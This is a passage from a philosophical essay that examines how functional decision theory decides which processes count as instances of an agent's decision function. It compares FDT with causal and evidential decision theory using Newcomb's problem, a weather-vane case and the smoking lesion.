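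The agent can check using ordinary methods. An exact copy needs hardly any checking, and two machines running the same code need only a little more, because a hardware fault can make them differ. If she can't see inside a process, she can give it a wide range of inputs and try hard to make it diverge from her. If a predictor is said to have a good record, she can run trials to find out whether its predictions track people's decisions or a trait correlated with them.

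Suppose a predictor checks the agent for a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. The gene doesn't change with her decision, so she can't treat it as linked to her decision process. She falls back on causal decision theory and takes both boxes. If the predictor instead simulates her, she can easily find the isomorphism between the simulation and her decision process, and she takes one box.

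We can tell the two predictors apart by changing the prizes. If the transparent box held $2,000,000, the agent would take both boxes and an accurate simulation would do the same, but her genes would not change. The vane fails a similar test. Let p be the probability that the vane is an instance with north standing for "tea". Tea is worth 105p + 55(1 − p) to her and coffee 8p + 58(1 − p), so she should choose tea only if p is above 0.03. To test whether the vane is such an instance, she can vary which drink is worth more on ten mornings, with no prize for a north wind, and see whether the vane follows her choices. An unconnected vane that is equally likely to point either way would match a fixed label on all ten mornings with probability 1/1,024.

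The comparison in the fourth step needs a repair, because its result can depend on what the agent expects to do. Suppose the simulation is 99% accurate. If the agent starts out 50% confident that the opaque box is full, her baseline is to take both boxes, with an expected value of $501,000. One-boxing is worth $990,000 under the isomorphism, so she takes one box. But if she expects to one-box, she should be 99% confident that the box is full, which raises the baseline to $991,000, so she takes both boxes. Once she realises that, she should expect the box to be empty, which lowers the baseline to $11,000 and makes one-boxing look better again. She can avoid this cycle by valuing the CDT act under the isomorphism too, as the calculation for the vane did. Taking both boxes is then worth $11,000 whatever she expected to do.

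With that repair, the pragmatic version passes the first three tests, and it seems the most useful of the proposals. Its drawbacks are practical. An agent who meets a predictor once, with no record to examine and no way to look inside it, will usually find no isomorphism and take both boxes. The advice also changes along MacAskill's series of predictors. The agent usually takes both boxes against a shrewd human judge of character but only one against a simulator. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box inside it and both outside. The author accepts all this, on the grounds that each switch comes where a usable isomorphism appears or changes.

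The author also concedes that some isomorphisms might hold if and only if the agent can't find them. Imagine a motorised vane that points north when coffee is worth more to the agent and south when tea is. She doesn't know how it works, but it has matched her choice of drink every morning for months, even as the values changed. Today tea is worth 8 and coffee 5, and for the first time she will get an extra 100 if the vane points north. Trusting the record, she expects 105 from coffee and 8 from tea, so she has coffee. But the motor responds only to the values of the drinks themselves, so the vane points south and she gets 5. If she had ignored the vane, she would have had tea, and the vane would have matched her choice again.

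An EDT agent who trusted the same record would make the same mistake, and a CDT agent wouldn't. Both the FDT agent and the EDT agent would learn from the mistake, losing 3 for each morning they needed to do so, so the case doesn't show that FDT has no advice to give. But it does show that a match over one range of inputs can fail over a wider one, so the agent has to decide how wide a range her tests should cover.

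### Dependence as a matter of opinion

Demski suggests we could treat FDT's suppositions as "subjective objects" instead of facts the agent must uncover. EDT seems to be an example of this working, because an EDT agent's own credences settle what varies with her act.

The simplest way for FDT to copy EDT's answer is to compare what the agent would expect if she learned that her algorithm was disposed to one-box with what she would expect if she learned that it was disposed to two-box. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT, which ranks policies by how good they looked before the agent had seen any evidence about her situation. If the predictor looks only at a gene, learning that her algorithm is disposed to one-box is evidence that she has the gene the predictor rewards, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, learning that her algorithm is disposed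 to smoke is evidence that she has the lesion, so she doesn't smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares offered FDT partly to avoid that result.

As a repair, the essay considers letting only the outputs of *other algorithms* vary with the agent's. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so she should hold it fixed. With the earlier values of 1 for smoking and −10 for cancer, and her credence in cancer held at 0.5, smoking is worth −4 and not smoking −5, so she smokes.

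Bentham's Bulldog answers with a modified case in which the lesion does no harm by itself. An algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion, and if she does, it damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. This algorithm's output is now correlated with hers, so the repaired theory lets it vary. If her credence in cancer is again 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, not smoking is better by 5. She gives up smoking because the lesion now does its damage through an algorithm, although her choice has no more influence on the damage than before.

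This is a good argument against anyone who identifies FDT's suppositions with conditional credences, and Demski's own report of the formal work gives it some support. *Logical induction* is a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Demski says that so far it has yielded only a conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT's and behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general.

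Someone who only wants advice can accept the collapse. The resulting theory disregards the vane and one-boxes against a simulator. It also differs from ordinary EDT in some cases. Suppose the opaque box is made of glass and the agent can see $1,000,000 inside. An ordinary EDT agent takes both boxes, since her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. An updateless agent compares the policies by their expected value before she saw the money. With a 99% accurate predictor, that was $990,000 for always taking one box and $11,000 for always taking both, so she takes one. But an evidential theorist can adopt that policy-based approach without mentioning algorithms, and FDT loses the relation that was supposed to distinguish a simulator from a gene.

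A defender of FDT could reply that suppositions can be subjective without being conditional credences. Causal theorists already distinguish what an agent would expect on learning that she does something from what she expects on supposing that she does it. An FDT agent might have a third kind of expectation, based on supposing that her function has a certain output.

An FDT agent might indeed rely on her own view of what depends on her function, but something has to guide that view. She could be certain that the drink and the vane are uncorrelated, yet become 90% confident of a north wind on supposing that her function outputs "tea", and only 10% confident on supposing "coffee". Tea is then worth 95 to her and coffee 18. An EDT agent with a strange prior could reach the same numbers, but a year of records would probably correct her. The FDT agent already accepts everything the records could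 show. To correct her, we would have to say that the vane doesn't depend on her function, which assumes the very fact about dependence we were trying to do without. So subjective dependence either follows the agent's evidence, which makes it a form of EDT, or needs a fact that makes it right or wrong, or is unconstrained, in which case she can prefer tea for no reason.

| Proposal | Disregards the vane | One-boxes against a simulator | Stays distinct from EDT | Cost |
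|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short labels fixed in advance | Yes | Unless the label is too long | Yes | A cut-off that no experiment supplies |
| Chalmers's causal structure | Yes | If it copies her reasoning | Yes | Excludes predictors that use other methods |
| Inference from her own output | Yes | Yes | Only with limits on the premises | The limits bring implementation back |
| Isomorphisms she can check | Yes, after testing | Yes, if she can check | Yes | Needs testing, and CDT when testing fails |
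| Dependence as conditional credence | Yes | Yes | Only by being updateless | About the same as EDT |
| Dependence as free supposition | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes | No evidence can correct it |

### Why a credence can't replace a missing fact

The pragmatic version weights an isomorphism by the probability that it holds. The same approach might seem to answer the whole implementation objection, since an agent who doesn't know whether something computes her function could assign a credence and choose accordingly.

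That is the right approach when there is something to be uncertain about. If a coin rolls under a cupboard, someone can be 50% confident that it landed heads, and a torch will show whether it did. The agent can likewise be uncertain whether a machine would keep matching her choices if the prizes changed. Even if she never tests this, her credence is about what the test would show.

Now suppose we stipulate that the vane is an instance but leave open which label is correct. Both labels fit everything the vane does and would do. Let c be her "credence" that north stands for "tea". Tea is worth 5 + 100c and coffee 108 − 100c, so she drinks tea if c is above 0.515. Coffee is better by 3 when c is 0.50, and tea is better by 1 when c is 0.52. No torch, experiment or expert could help her choose between these values. She couldn't bet on the label either, because nobody could tell who had won. Her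 choice of c is therefore arbitrary too, and it hides the first arbitrary choice.

In the vane case, the two labels are mirror images, so an agent with no reason to favour either could give each a weight of 0.5 and drink her coffee. But she can't use symmetry to weight a narrow description of her function against a broad one, or a description that includes the colour of her room against one that leaves it out, because neither pair is symmetric.

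An agent can still be uncertain *whether* there is a fact. Suppose she has credence g that some correct theory of implementation makes a predictor's simulation an instance of her function. Otherwise, she thinks, there is no fact and she should follow CDT. With the usual prizes and 99% accuracy, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 in the first case and behind by $1,000 in the second. She should take one box if

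979,000 × g > 1,000 × (1 − g),

which holds when g is above about 0.001. Critics of FDT would have to be extraordinarily confident to get her to take both boxes. This defence is legitimate, because her credence is about which theory is true. But it works only because CDT tells her what to do if there is no fact. FDT by itself has nothing to put in that part of the calculation.

### One event and one type of process

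Most of these difficulties arise because an FDT agent has to recognise a *type* of process wherever it occurs, whereas a CDT agent has to locate a single event, her act, and physics then determines what it affects.

Suppose we film the agent choosing her drink and circle the event that counts as her act. If the signal in her arm also sets off a sprinkler in the garden, that is one of the act's effects, even if nobody has noticed the connection or has a word for it. Circling her brain is less help to FDT, because a machine in another galaxy can count as running her function even if no chain of causes leads to it from her brain. Whether it counts depends on what makes two processes the same kind of process, and circling her brain doesn't settle that.

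CDT agents also use types to learn about effects. To learn what coffee does to the vane, an experimenter compares many mornings and has to treat them all as mornings with coffee. A badly chosen type leaves the experimenter with a false or muddled belief about what the coffee caused, but doesn't change what it caused. In FDT, by contrast, something is an instance because it belongs to the type.

The contrast also makes CDT's task look easier than it is. We can use physics to trace an act's effects only after specifying what to suppose in its place, and in Ahmed's bet two ways of supposing led to opposite choices. The agent with a scanner on her motor nerve also had to decide what to count as her act. So a CDT agent needs more than an event and the laws of nature, although the extra decisions rarely affect what she should do.

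There is nothing wrong with types in general. A virologist can establish that patients on two continents have the same strain of a virus by comparing its genetic sequence, without tracing how it travelled. Some strains are borderline, but the virologist doesn't face two equally good readings of one sample that require opposite treatments. The sequence is long, every sample is read by the same method, and a chance match is very improbable. A simulator that matches the agent across many different problems is like the virus in these respects, but a vane that has only two positions and doesn't respond to its surroundings is not.

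However, searching everywhere for a type turns up coincidences. Suppose there are a million unconnected two-position devices in the world, each equally likely to be in either position, and the agent compares them all with her choices in twenty problems. If either position can stand for either choice, she should expect about two devices to match her perfectly by luck. Ten more problems would almost certainly rule out both. MacAskill's economy could also resemble her algorithm by coincidence, but the resemblance would have to continue as her problems changed.

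A CDT agent can usually skip this search because she starts from her own body and traces the effects of what it does. But if she thinks she might be one of the predictor's simulations, she has to do the search too, unless she denies that computation is enough for a mind.
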